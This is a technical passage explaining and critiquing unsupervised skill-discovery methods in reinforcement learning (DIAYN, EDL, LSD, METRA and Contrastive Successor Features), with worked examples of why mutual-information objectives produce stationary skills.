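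Eysenbach and colleagues state in their abstract that DIAYN learns a skill that "solves the benchmark task despite never receiving the true task reward." This is true of training, because the task reward had no effect on the weights of either network. The pole-balancing and hill-climbing skills would have been the same if those problems had no reward.

DIAYN does not identify which of its skills does a given task. It outputs a policy and a list of 50 labels, and nothing in them indicates that skill 7 runs forwards and skill 8 flops on its nose. Training rewards either behaviour if the discriminator can recognize it. To find the runner, Eysenbach and colleagues ran the skills and scored them with the task reward. Trying 50 skills for one episode of 1,000 steps each takes 50,000 scored steps. That is few compared with training from scratch, but an agent that received no information about the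 task could not do it. More exactly, then, DIAYN learned a set of behaviours without the reward, and the researchers used the reward to pick one that did the task.

A large enough set of arbitrary behaviours might contain a good one by luck, so the best of the 50 trained skills should be compared with untrained ones. Before training, none of the 50 pendulum skills kept the pole up, and the robots' skills did not travel as far as they did after training. Choosing the best of many untrained skills would therefore not have produced a running cheetah.

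Selecting the best skill matters more in another experiment. Diversity Is All You Need compares DIAYN's skills with VIME, a curiosity method that trains a single policy to explore, on three simple rewards for running, jumping and moving away from the starting point. Some DIAYN skills did well on each reward, while the VIME policy did poorly on all three. This fairly demonstrates why a set of skills is useful, since the user can choose a different skill for each reward. It is weaker evidence that DIAYN explores better, because DIAYN is credited with the best of its many skills on each reward, while VIME has only one policy for all three.

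### Fine-tuning the best skill

After using the benchmark reward to find the highest-scoring skill for each robot, Eysenbach and colleagues kept that skill's z fixed and trained it further on the same reward to improve it. They started from the pretrained weights of both the policy and the critic. The critic had learned to predict the pseudo-reward, not the benchmark reward, but they found that reusing it still made learning faster. The control was a network of the same size that started from random weights.

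Averaged over five random seeds, the pretrained networks learned the task faster on the Half Cheetah, the Hopper and the Ant. This is unsurprising for the cheetah, which already ran forwards when fine-tuning began. But none of the Ant's skills scored better than standing still, so pretraining had not already solved its task. The Ant may have learned to coordinate its legs in a way that helped it walk straight as well as in arcs.

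The learning curves leave out pretraining, which can take many steps. Eysenbach and colleagues plot training for up to 1,000 epochs, which they equate with at most 1 million steps. (They also describe an epoch as 1,000 episodes, but 1,000 steps would fit that total.) For the Half Cheetah, 1 million steps is about 14 hours of simulated time. The experiment therefore supports the claim that pretraining reduces the number of steps on which someone must evaluate the reward, but not that it saves time on a single task whose reward is easy to compute.

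### Combining skills with a meta-controller

A single skill is not enough for a task that requires several movements in sequence. For these tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues trained a meta-controller that chooses a new skill after a fixed number of steps, without changing the skills themselves.

Earlier methods often trained the skills and the controller together on one task. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the controller then stops choosing skills that perform badly at first, so those skills never improve. DIAYN's uniform sampling also avoids this problem.

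*Diversity Is All You Need* introduced two tasks in which a meta-controller chose among the learned skills. In the first, the Half Cheetah had to get over a series of hurdles, and the meta-controller chose a new skill every 10 steps (0.5 simulated seconds). In the second, the Ant had to visit five waypoints in a set order, earning 1 point for each, and the meta-controller chose a new skill every 100 steps (5 simulated seconds).

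Like the robot that must reach a distant door, the Ant gets a sparse reward in the waypoint task. An agent that chooses torques directly makes 1,000 decisions in a 1,000-step episode, while the meta-controller makes only ten. Even a random choice of skill may send the Ant walking for 5 seconds, and if it reaches a waypoint by chance, the meta-controller has only a few choices to credit for the reward. But the meta-controller also has coarser control, so an Ant that walks in arcs and can change skill only every 5 seconds may easily miss its target.

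On both tasks, the meta-controller with DIAYN's skills outperformed VIME and two standard algorithms without a hierarchy. It did even better on the waypoints when the discriminator could see only the Ant's centre of mass, a choice that brings human knowledge of the task into pretraining. As with fine-tuning, DIAYN's agent had already learned to move, while the other algorithms had to learn this and solve the task at the same time. Eysenbach and colleagues describe the benefit as replacing a complicated set of actions with a set of useful skills. The results fit that description, but both tasks reward moving around, which the pretrained skills already did.

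### Imitating a demonstration

A user can also pick out a skill with a demonstration, without writing a reward at all. The demonstration is a list of states s₁, s₂, …, with no record of the actions that produced them. Eysenbach and colleagues applied the discriminator to each state in the list and chose the skill with the largest product:

ẑ = argmax over z of q(z|s₁) × q(z|s₂) × …

When all skills are equally likely and the discriminator is exact, this rule picks the skill most likely to have produced those states. Because it multiplies probabilities, one very low value can outweigh many higher ones. Suppose a demonstration has ten states. Skill A gets a probability of 0.3 in all of them, while skill B gets 0.6 in nine and 0.0001 in the tenth. A's product is about six times larger than B's, even though B has the higher probability in nine of the ten states. The rule therefore favours a skill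 that visits every state the expert visited, even if it also goes elsewhere. The order of the states doesn't affect the product.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested whether the Half Cheetah could imitate four expert demonstrations. It imitated standing upright, standing on its nose and flipping onto its back, but failed to imitate a handstand. The method can only choose from skills the agent already has, and it returns the one the discriminator considers most likely, even if none of them is a handstand.

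"Diversity Is All You Need" compared fixed and learned priors on 600 imitation tasks in the classic control problems, where it could measure the distance between the demonstrated states and the states the chosen skill then visited. An agent with 50 skills came closer to the demonstrations than one with 5, as one would expect if more skills leave smaller gaps between them. The "experts" were skills from other DIAYN runs with different random seeds, so the agent did not already have the exact skill it had to imitate. But this also meant that every demonstration was the kind of behaviour DIAYN tends to produce, so the tasks don't show how well the method would copy a person.

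For each task in the same tests, Eysenbach and colleagues recorded the probability that the discriminator gave to the chosen skill before the agent ran it. The higher this probability was, the closer the agent came to the demonstration, for every version of the method they tested. They suggest that in a safety-critical setting, a user could check the probability first and not attempt the imitation if it is low.

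A low score is a good reason to stop, because no skill stands out as a match. A high score is less reassuring outside these tests. The discriminator's probabilities across skills sum to 1, so they measure how much better one skill fits than the others, not whether any of them fits well. For example, if two skills are centred on −1 and +1 on a line, each with normally distributed positions of standard deviation 1, an exact discriminator gives the left-hand skill a probability of 0.88 for an expert at −1. For an expert at −5, that probability rises to 0.99995, although the imitation will miss by about 4 units. This problem rarely comes up when the experts are other DIAYN skills, because they mostly stay in regions where the agent's own skills also go, but a human demonstrator might well go further out.

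## Why can distinct skills barely move?

In 2018, the Ant robot trained with DIAYN walked in arcs. When *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) trained DIAYN on the Ant again, the robot learned to hold its legs in different positions but hardly left its starting point.

Distinct skills may barely move for two reasons. First, the objective is based on mutual information, which does not depend on distance. Second, during training, an agent tends to earn more reward in states it already knows than in states it has never visited. A perfect learning algorithm would remove only the second cause.

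### One centimetre or ten metres

Suppose two skills each hold a robot at a fixed spot on a line, with the two spots 1 cm apart. The robot wobbles, so its position under each skill follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm. An observer who always names the nearer spot is wrong only when the robot strays more than 5 mm, or five standard deviations, towards the other one. This happens about once in 3.5 million observations. The mutual information is therefore less than a millionth of a nat below its maximum of ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

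If the spots are instead 10 m apart and the robot wobbles by 1 m, the midpoint is still five standard deviations from each spot. The observer is therefore wrong just as often, and the mutual information is the same.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a skill given a position depends only on the ratio of the two bell curves' heights at that position. Stretching the line by a factor of 1,000 makes both curves 1,000 times wider and 1,000 times lower, so the ratio at corresponding points does not change. Park and colleagues point out that the same holds for any reversible transformation of the states. The objective therefore has infinitely many optima, and many of them involve hardly any movement.

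Distance does matter while the two curves overlap, but only relative to the size of the wobble:

| Distance between the spots, in standard deviations | Mutual information in nats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.337 |
| 4 | 0.633 |
| 6 | 0.689 |
| 10 | 0.693 |

With a wobble of 1 mm, two skills 6 mm apart already have over 99% of the available information. Moving them 10 m apart would add less than 0.005 nats. A larger separation would be worthwhile only if the wobble were larger, so DIAYN adds a bonus for random actions to increase the wobble.

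With so many equally good optima, Park and colleagues expect training to settle on whichever is easiest to reach, and for a robot with many joints that is usually a pose. In their main experiments, z is a pair of numbers drawn from a bell curve instead of a label from 1 to 50. The discriminator outputs its own pair, μ(s), and the reward is

r = −½‖z − μ(s)‖² + constant

This reward is highest when the discriminator recovers z exactly. An Ant could make that possible by bending two joints by 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees, for each unit of z. The discriminator would then only have to multiply the two angles by 20.

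In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) trace the problem to the definition of mutual information. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ by comparing their probabilities state by state, without using the distance between states. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) gives the example of four skills in a grid maze that each stay in a different cell. They have the highest mutual information possible for four skills, ln 4, but visit only four cells. The paper therefore makes covering the state space a separate aim, alongside keeping the skills distinguishable.

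### Familiar states pay ln N and new ones pay nothing

An agent that is still learning has a reason to prefer nearby skills to distant ones, and *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) works out how strong that reason is. An agent that already knew the whole environment would have no reason to prefer either, because both score the same.

With N equally likely skills, p(z) is 1/N, and DIAYN's pseudo-reward becomes

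r = ln q(z|s) − ln(1/N) = ln q(z|s) + ln N

When only one skill visits a state, a well-trained discriminator gives that skill a probability of 1 there. Since ln 1 is 0, the reward is ln N. The discriminator has no examples of a state that no skill has ever visited. Campos and colleagues assume that for such a state it gives every skill the same probability, so q is 1/N and the reward is −ln N + ln N = 0.

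With 50 skills, the agent thus receives up to 3.91 nats of reward per step in familiar states and none in new ones. Spending 20 steps in new states can reduce its total reward by 78 nats, and the next update makes the actions that led there less likely. Before training, the policy's random weights produce a small range of movements around the starting point. The discriminator learns to divide up that range, and the reward then favours staying inside it, so training reinforces what the random initial policy already did. The potential loss from exploring grows with the number of skills N, because the maximum reward per step is ln N.

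This loss can be temporary. If one skill keeps returning to a new state, the discriminator learns to associate the state with that skill, and the reward there rises towards ln N, its maximum. The agent gives up reward to explore and, at best, ends up with the reward it was getting before. It keeps avoiding exploration because the reward doesn't depend on distance. If distant states eventually gave more reward, an agent that valued future reward enough would gain by going there.

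*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) gives the same diagnosis and adds that the preference for known states begins once the discriminator can tell the skills apart. Before that, known states also yield little reward.

The figure of 0 assumes that the discriminator cannot tell the skills apart in places the agent has never visited. But a neural network gives some answer for every input, and Campos and colleagues themselves show a trained discriminator extending its labels into such places. In the earlier example of two skills centred on −1 and +1 on a line, with a standard deviation of 1, the left-hand skill earns 0.57 nats at −1. If the discriminator extrapolates correctly, the skill earns 0.69 nats at −5, even on its first visit. In open space, the reward can therefore favour moving outwards a little, until the discriminator is nearly certain.

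In a maze, extrapolation can have the opposite effect. Suppose a corridor leads left and then bends back to the right, behind an area that another skill occupies. A discriminator that has never seen the far end of the corridor may well assign it to that other skill, and the skill that followed the corridor would get a negative reward. The comparison of ln N with 0 therefore simplifies what happens at the edge of the known region. The reward for a new state can be positive or negative, but it never exceeds ln N.

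### Collecting the states first

Campos and colleagues tested their analysis with an agent moving through two-dimensional mazes. One baseline used DIAYN's form of the reward, and another estimated the same mutual information from the probability of each state under a skill. With both baselines, the agent left much of the mazes unvisited.

Their remedy, Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL), takes the job of finding new states away from the skills. It has three stages:

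1. A separate exploration policy collects states, with the aim of visiting all of them about equally often. The skills play no part in this.
2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, sorts the collected states into groups. Each group becomes one value of z, and the decoder q(s|z) gives the probability of a state within group z.
3. A policy receives z and learns to reach the states in that group, with ln q(s|z) as its reward.

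The reward in the last stage follows from the other form of the mutual information, H(S) − H(S|Z). Because the first stage has fixed the distribution of states, H(S) is a constant, and all that remains is to make the states predictable from the skill. If the decoder describes each group as a bell curve of width σ around a centre c, the reward is

ln q(s|z) = −‖s − c‖² / (2σ²) + constant

With σ at 1 m, an agent 10 m from the centre gets −50 and an agent 5 m away gets −12.5, leaving out the constant. The reward rises as the agent approaches, whether or not the policy has been there before, because the decoder learned from the exploration data and not from the policy's own experience. Distance has come back in through the shape of the decoder. (It is distance in a straight line, so a wall between the agent and its target can leave the agent stuck on the wrong side.)

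Campos and colleagues found that EDL's skills covered the mazes much better than the baselines' did. However, in a maze with a bottleneck, the exploration stage failed and an oracle had to supply the states. This result shows that the second and third stages can turn well-spread states into well-spread skills. It is not evidence that the first stage works, and agents most need help with exploring at narrow passages. EDL usefully separates exploration from the other stages, so that it can be worked on by itself, but does not solve it.

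Skills that travel far are harder to learn for robots with many joints. Park and colleagues ran EDL's exploration stage on the Ant and on a simulated humanoid, and concluded that an exploration signal alone was not enough to produce large, consistent movements. Park, Rybkin and Levine suggest this is because an agent that seeks new states can keep finding new combinations of joint angles almost indefinitely without travelling far.

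Other methods still use the skills themselves to explore and try to offset the penalty for new states. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) trains several discriminators instead of one and gives the agent a bonus where they disagree. Suppose that in some state one discriminator gives two skills probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while another gives 0.1 and 0.9. Their average is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, although each discriminator has an entropy of only 0.33. The difference, 0.37 nats, measures the uncertainty about that state that more training could remove. As the discriminators train on more examples, they come to agree and the bonus disappears. It also disappears if they all give the skills equal probabilities, so the method relies on networks extrapolating differently. The paper reports that the bonus improved skill learning in a four-room grid and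 across 57 Atari games.

*Direct then Diffuse* (Kamienny, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2021) splits each skill into two parts. In the first, the agent goes to a particular region, and in the second, it moves at random there. New skills start where old ones end, so the set grows outwards like a tree, and the agent moves at random at the edge of the known region instead of around the starting point. In navigation and control environments, these skills solved tasks with sparse rewards better than earlier methods did.

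These remedies all address the second cause. Even with them, once two skills are easy to tell apart, moving them further apart does not increase the mutual information.

### Would more randomness have helped?

There is a fair objection to the maze experiments. Eysenbach and colleagues never claimed that mutual information alone would spread skills out. They argued that an agent has to act at random as well, and they gave the entropy of its actions a weight of 0.1. In describing their baselines, Campos and colleagues set that weight to zero. Their appendix does list a small entropy bonus for the agents, with weights between 0.001 and 0.025, but that is still 4 to 100 times smaller than DIAYN's. (The comparison is rough, since the effect of a weight also depends on the learning algorithm and the scale of the reward.)

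DIAYN's test in a box suggests that the weight matters, since skills explored more at a weight of 1 than at 0.01. The mazes therefore show how a close relative of DIAYN behaves with little randomness, and a run at 0.1 would have tested the published method better.

The objection does less to weaken the ln N against 0 analysis. The agent receives the entropy bonus for acting randomly in familiar and new states alike, so the bonus gives it no direct incentive to seek new ones. The bonus is also small, at most about a tenth of the reward for a state that identifies its skill on the Half Cheetah at a weight of 0.1. Random actions can still carry the agent into new states by accident and force neighbouring skills further apart.

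The hallway experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues is a better defense of DIAYN. The skills started in a narrow hallway, left it, and separated in the large room beyond. The agent took early steps that earned no intrinsic reward in order to reach states that earned a high reward later.

This result is compatible with the analysis of Campos and colleagues. In a narrow hallway that all the skills share, the discriminator can hardly tell them apart, so the reward is about 0 in both familiar and new stretches, and the agent gives up no reward by going on. Exploring is penalized only where the skills have already found enough space to be distinguishable, and a larger area around the start would give them that space at once. If the hallway had been wide enough for the skills to settle at different spots, the same objective could have kept them there.

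The agent also has to reach the room by chance before it can learn that going there earns reward. The paper doesn't report how often an untrained agent got there. In the box, the agent starts in the centre of a square with sides of length 1 and can move up to 0.1 along each axis per step, so it can reach a wall in five steps. Even if it draws every step at random, it typically drifts half the width of the box within about 75 steps. Eysenbach and colleagues placed 25 goals evenly over this box and found that the skills covered it well enough for a meta-controller to complete the task by choosing a single skill. But random movement already reaches nearly all of the box. The hallway and the box therefore show that DIAYN can spread its skills over areas the agent has found, but they are weak evidence that it finds new ones.

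### The Ant that stayed in place

The 2022 experiments are a harder test, because an Ant that moves its joints at random does not get far. Park and colleagues also answered the objection about entropy by trying six fixed entropy weights from 0.003 to 1, including DIAYN's original 0.1, and a version of soft actor-critic that adjusts the weight during training. They used the automatic version for DIAYN with a pair of numbers as z, and the Ant still learned only postures. The result was the same with a five-dimensional z and an entropy weight of 0.3.

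They also measured how much each method's skills changed the robot's state between the start and the end of an episode. On the Half Cheetah and the Ant, DIAYN's skills changed the state less than a random policy did. The 2018 paper doesn't report this measurement, but it describes an Ant that walks in four directions, which clearly travels further than one that only holds a pose.

The setups differ in several ways:

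| | Eysenbach and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latent variable z | a label; number of Ant skills not stated | two or five continuous numbers, or one of 16 labels |
| Longest episode | 1,000 steps | 200 steps |
| Entropy weight | 0.1 | automatic, or 0.3 with five numbers |
| Amount of training | up to 1 million steps in the plots; not stated for the Ant's skills | 2 million episodes, or up to 400 million steps |
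| Position on the floor in the state | not stated | included |
| Scaling of the state | not stated | every dimension normalized |

An Ant with 16 discrete skills and a Half Cheetah with 8 also showed only small changes in state, so the switch to continuous skills is not enough to explain the result.

The length of training looks like a more promising explanation. Park and colleagues trained a meta-controller to get the Half Cheetah over hurdles using DIAYN's discrete skills. It did worse with skills pretrained for 2 million episodes than for 500,000. They attribute this to the objective, which rewards predictable states and so turned the skills increasingly into poses as training continued. If the same happens on the Ant, the walking skills of 2018 may have been an early stage that further training would have removed.

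But counting steps probably overstates the difference. In the later experiments, the networks were updated 400,000 times, in 100,000 rounds of 4 updates each. Soft actor-critic normally makes one update per step, so a run of 1 million steps at that rate would have had more updates than the rerun. The hurdle result also comes from a different robot.

Episode length may have contributed. If an Ant needs 20 steps to leave the states that all skills share, those steps take up a tenth of a 200-step episode but only a fiftieth of a 1,000-step one. Normalizing the state could matter too. It doesn't change the exact mutual information, but a network may learn to detect small joint movements sooner when they are on the same scale as the other state variables. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time, so their experiments don't show which one stopped the Ant from walking.

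Several results make it unlikely that the 2022 rerun of DIAYN was a fluke. Park and colleagues repeated their experiments eight times, and they cite a 2021 report of static postures by another group, Gu and colleagues. In 2023, Park, Rybkin and Levine again found that DIAYN covered little ground on the Ant and the Half Cheetah, without ending any episodes early. Their work is not fully independent, because it shares its first author with the 2022 paper, but Sergey Levine also co-wrote DIAYN. The Hopper also learned only static poses when its episodes continued after a fall.

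Park and colleagues also trained a version of DIAYN whose discriminator saw only the robot's horizontal position. Posture no longer identified a skill, so the Ant had to move across the floor to earn its reward, but its skills still did not reach far. We would expect this from the example of the two spots on a line, because a few clearly separated places near the start are enough to tell the skills apart.

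## Does rewarding distance make skills cover more ground?

DIAYN's reward stops growing once the skills are easy to tell apart. In 2022, Park and colleagues reran DIAYN and proposed Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), whose reward keeps growing as the robot moves away from its starting point. METRA, which followed in 2023, measures distance in time steps. In the papers that introduced LSD and METRA, their skills covered far more ground than DIAYN's, but researchers disagree about why.

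### A map that cannot stretch distances

LSD starts from Variational Intrinsic Control, in which a network infers the skill from the first and last states of an episode. Park and colleagues give that network a particular form. A learned function φ assigns every state a point on a map with as many dimensions as z. The network's guess for z is the displacement on the map between the first state s₀ and the last state s_T. If the network's probabilities follow a bell curve around this guess, the log-probability of the right skill is, up to a constant,

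−½‖z − (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))‖² = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z − ½‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖² + constant

The dot product is large when the displacement is long and points in the direction of z. The squared term penalizes long displacements, so the whole expression is highest when the displacement equals z. LSD keeps only the dot product.

By itself, the dot product is easy to inflate, because φ could multiply every coordinate by a million while the robot hardly moves. LSD therefore limits φ:

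‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

This is a Lipschitz condition with constant 1, so distances on the map can't exceed distances between the states. An Ant that signals z by bending two joints by 0.05 radians relies on a network that multiplies the angles by 20. Under the constraint, a change of 0.05 in the state moves the robot at most 0.05 on the map, and moving 10 on the map requires the state to change by at least 10. Park and colleagues enforce the limit with spectral normalization, which divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector.

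Discrete skills need codes for z that prevent two skills from both being rewarded for reaching the same place. If two skills have the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), a map that places a distant spot at (10, 10) would reward both for going there. Park and colleagues instead use codes that average to zero, here (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A shared destination at (x, y) then earns x − y under one skill and y − x under the other, so the two rewards sum to zero.

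"Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery" compared LSD with six earlier methods on the Ant and a simulated humanoid, with eight runs each. It counted the 1-by-1 squares of floor that the robot entered in 200 episodes with random skills. LSD covered more squares than all the baselines, including versions whose discriminator saw only the robot's position. Of 16 discrete skills that LSD learned on the Ant, five moved the robot across the floor, six turned it, three held a pose and two flipped it over. In three robot-arm environments, LSD also moved an object in the most directions, although every method's reward for learning skills there used only the object's position.

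LSD's weakness is that it measures the distance between states, which are lists of numbers, in a straight line. This distance depends on the units, which is why Park and colleagues normalize the states. It means little for camera images, because switching on a light changes nearly every pixel, while a robot that crosses a room may change only a few.

### From mutual information to a Wasserstein distance

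METRA, short for Metric-Aware Abstraction, addresses this weakness. Park, Rybkin and Levine start from the fact that mutual information compares two distributions. One, p(s,z), contains the states and skills that actually occur together. The other, p(s)p(z), pairs each state with a skill drawn at random. METRA replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which ignores distance, with the *Wasserstein distance*, the least average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. This gives the *Wasserstein dependency measure*:

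I_W(S;Z) = W(p(s,z), p(s)p(z))

For example, two equally likely skills might hold a robot at two spots a distance D apart. The first skill always goes with the left spot in the actual pairs, but only half the time in the random pairs. Turning one distribution into the other means moving half of the probability over the distance D, so the measure is D/2, assuming that changing a skill's label counts as a distance of at least D. The measure is 0.5 cm for spots 1 cm apart and 5 m for spots 10 m apart, while the mutual information is 0.693 nats in both cases.

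The measure is hard to compute directly. By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, it also equals the largest value of

E[f(s,z)] over actual pairs − E[f(s,z)] over random pairs

where f is any scoring function that changes no faster than the distance between its inputs. Park, Rybkin and Levine write f as a dot product φ(s)·ψ(z), apply it only to the last state of an episode, and set ψ(z) = z. They also choose codes for z that average to zero. In the random pairs, the state and the skill are independent, so their average score is E[φ(s_T)]·E[z] = 0. What remains is the average of φ(s_T)·z. The starting state doesn't depend on z either, so subtracting φ(s₀)·z leaves the average unchanged, and the objective becomes

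E[(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z]

This is LSD's objective. Park, Rybkin and Levine conclude that LSD was already maximizing a Wasserstein dependency measure, using straight-line distance between states, and that the derivation explains why LSD's codes must average to zero. A drawback of the simplifications is that setting ψ(z) = z favours skills that move in a straight line on the map.

METRA uses temporal distance, the smallest number of environment steps needed to get from one state to another. Two points on either side of a wall may be 10 cm apart but 50 steps apart. This distance is the same whether the agent observes coordinates or images.

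Training doesn't have to calculate these distances, because it is enough to require that consecutive states lie at most 1 apart on the map. A path of k steps then covers at most k, so no two states can be further apart on the map than the number of steps between them.

### What a step earns

METRA's reward for a single step from s to s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

When these rewards are added over an episode, every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

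(φ(s₁) − φ(s₀))·z + (φ(s₂) − φ(s₁))·z + … + (φ(s_T) − φ(s_{T−1}))·z = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z

The total therefore depends only on where the agent starts and ends. If z has length 1, an episode of 200 steps can earn at most 200:

| What the skill does for 200 steps | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Moves 1 unit per step in the direction of z | 200 |
| Moves 1 unit per step at 60° to z | 100 |
| Moves out along z for 100 steps and back for 100 | 0 |
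| Stands still | 0 |

Under DIAYN with 50 skills, a robot that stands still in a pose the discriminator recognizes earns 3.91 nats per step, or 782 over the same episode.

The cancellation is exact only if all steps count equally. METRA trains its policy with a discount factor of 0.99, so each step counts 1% less than the one before. Going out and back then earns about 40, and going straight earns about 87, so the agent still does best by moving away.

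The reward also changes the incentive to leave the known region. A DIAYN skill that already occupies states that identify it can lose up to ln N in reward per step by leaving them. A METRA skill gets no reward for staying where it is, so it has no such reward to lose. It still depends on φ giving sensible values for states the agent has never visited, which are absent from the training data.

When z has two numbers, the map has only two dimensions, and the rewards can be largest when these represent whatever takes longest to cross. A robot can change its posture in a few steps, but crossing an open floor takes a whole episode. Park, Rybkin and Levine plotted the learned maps of the Ant and of a humanoid that saw only images, and both maps represented the two floor coordinates. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a squared version of the objective with a linear φ selects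 the longest axes of the state space, as principal component analysis does. METRA thus covers the floor rather than every leg position. With more dimensions, and especially with discrete labels, its skills also included backflips and static poses.

Distances on the map are the same in both directions, but temporal distances may not be. A robot might fall off a ledge in 10 steps and need 300 to climb back. The map can then place the top and bottom at most 10 apart, so it understates how long the climb takes. Park, Rybkin and Levine consider this a minor problem in their test environments, where most movements are reversible, but expect it to be more restrictive elsewhere.

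### Five simulated environments

Park, Rybkin and Levine tested METRA in five environments, three of which gave the agent nothing but camera images of 64 by 64 pixels:

| Environment | Observation | Steps per episode | Latent variable z | What coverage counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 29 numbers | 200 | 2 numbers | 1-by-1 squares of floor |
| Half Cheetah | 18 numbers | 200 | one of 16 labels | 1-unit stretches of track |
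| Quadruped | images | 400 | 4 numbers | 1-by-1 squares of floor |
| Humanoid | images | 400 | 2 numbers | 1-by-1 squares of floor |
| Kitchen, with a robot arm | images | 50 | one of 24 labels | six set tasks, such as opening a microwave |

To measure coverage, they drew 48 skills at random and counted the squares, stretches or tasks that these skills reached together. They repeated this with eight random seeds and plotted coverage over training. The other skill-learning methods were DIAYN, LSD, DADS (which rewards skills whose next states are predictable) and Contrastive Intrinsic Control (which adds an exploration bonus).

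METRA had the best coverage in most environments. LSD also learned to travel on the Ant and the Half Cheetah, but it failed with images, as expected of a method that measures straight-line distances between pixels. METRA was the only method that learned to move the Quadruped and the Humanoid around. Park, Rybkin and Levine believe it was the first unsupervised method to learn varied locomotion from images on these robots.

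They call these experiments free of prior knowledge, but they gave the floors a colour gradient so that the agent could work out its location from the image. On a uniform floor, two distant places can look identical, and φ would have to assign them the same point. The result depends on what a person made visible to the agent, as in the example of the box that Klyubin's agent couldn't sense.

The METRA paper also compares METRA with six methods that seek out new states without learning distinct skills, one of which also uses successor features (discussed below). It counts every place an agent visited during training, which favours the exploration methods because they don't have to be able to return to those places. Because the learning algorithms differed, every method had the same running time. METRA again did best in most environments, including the Ant, where the exploration methods produced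 mostly chaotic movements.

These figures measure how far a robot travels, not how varied its behaviour is. For an Ant with a two-dimensional map, METRA's reward favours distance travelled anyway. The result is still real, since the method had no information about which of the 29 numbers were floor coordinates.

The agent can also use the map φ to reach a goal state g by setting z to the direction of φ(g) − φ(s). On the walking robots, it can recompute this direction at every step. Used this way without more training, METRA's skills outperformed LEXA, a method designed for reaching goals, on five sets of goals.

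However, METRA needs a lot of interaction with the environment. On the Quadruped and the Humanoid, it makes only one network update for every 16 simulator steps. Each run took less than a day, but a physical robot can't collect experience that quickly.

### Does METRA maximize mutual information after all?

*Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) argues that mutual information can explain most of METRA's success. MISL stands for mutual information skill learning. The paper's senior author, Benjamin Eysenbach, was also first author on the DIAYN paper.

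Their argument begins with how METRA enforces its constraint. Write v for φ(s′) − φ(s), the movement on the map in one step. In their account, METRA trains φ to maximize

E[v·z] + λ(1 − E[‖v‖²])

The multiplier λ rises when steps on the map are too long and falls when they are short. Because the same λ applies to all pairs of states, it can control only the average squared length. Half of the steps could have a squared length of 2 and the other half a length of 0. Zheng and colleagues prove that the best φ for this objective has an average squared length of exactly 1. After training METRA on the Ant for 20 million steps, they measured an average of 0.9884 over 10,000 transitions. The individual values varied, so they conclude that METRA does not satisfy the constraint for every pair.

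METRA's published algorithm counts the unused allowance of each short step for at most ε = 0.001, so it averages min(0.001, 1 − ‖v‖²) instead of 1 − ‖v‖². Zheng and colleagues leave ε out of their account because it is so small, but a smaller cap means that short steps can offset less of the excess from long ones. In the example, each motionless step would contribute 0.001 instead of 1, which can't offset the −1 from each long step, and λ would keep rising. Once λ settles, the squared lengths exceed 1 by at most 0.001 on average. METRA therefore comes closer to limiting every visited step than they suggest, and their measured average of 0.9884 is compatible with either account. The difference may not matter much for the skills, since they also found, with only two seeds, that the Ant's coverage was robust to changes in ε.

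Their next step connects the training of φ to *contrastive learning*, in which a network learns to score matching pairs above mismatched ones. One lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions is

E[v·z] − E[ln E[exp(v·z′)]]

where z′ is a skill drawn at random. The first part rewards steps that line up with the skill that produced them. The second subtracts a score for how well the same steps fit random skills. For short steps on a map with d dimensions, this subtraction is approximately ‖v‖²/(2d), which is a penalty on length like METRA's. With two dimensions and a step of length 1, the exact value is 0.236 and the approximation gives 0.25. At length 3, they are 1.59 and 2.25. On the trained Ant, Zheng and colleagues measured a slope of 0.2309 where the approximation predicts 0.25.

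So METRA trains its map φ on something close to a bound on mutual information. The match is not exact because it requires λ to equal 1/(2d), while METRA adjusts λ during training. The cap on short steps also makes METRA's penalty more abrupt than the contrastive one. An experiment by Zheng and colleagues is more convincing evidence, since they replaced METRA's loss for φ with the contrastive bound and got the same coverage on the Ant.

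### The part that METRA's policy ignores

In DIAYN, the discriminator and the policy both increase the same bound. METRA trains φ with a penalty on length, but its policy receives only v·z. Zheng and colleagues call the missing part an anti-exploration term. Its effect on a two-dimensional map is easy to calculate:

| Movement on the map in one step | METRA's reward, v·z | Reward from the full bound |
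|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Length 1, in the direction of z | 1 | 0.76 |
| Length 3, in the direction of z | 3 | 1.41 |
| Length 1, at 80° to z | 0.17 | −0.06 |

Under the full bound, a step three times as long earns less than twice as much. The bottom row may matter more early in training, when the skills are still imprecise. An agent that starts to move in only roughly the right direction earns a little from METRA's reward, but under the full bound it would earn more by standing still.

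When Zheng and colleagues put the missing term back into the policy's reward in their method, the Ant failed to discover skills. LSD had dropped a similar penalty, −½‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖², from the objective of Variational Intrinsic Control. Both methods make the same change to the policy's reward, but LSD describes it as maximizing distance, while Zheng and colleagues describe it as removing an obstacle to exploration.

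What the policy then maximizes is no longer mutual information alone. Zheng and colleagues show that, approximately, it is a lower bound on

I(S,S′;Z) − I(S,S′;φ(S′) − φ(S))

The first term is the information that a transition gives about the skill. The second is the information that movement on the map gives about the transition, and subtracting it favours a map that discards detail. This is an information bottleneck objective.

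### Contrastive Successor Features

Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to design a simpler method, Contrastive Successor Features (CSF). It trains φ directly on the contrastive bound, so it needs neither λ nor ε. Like METRA, it rewards the policy with v·z.

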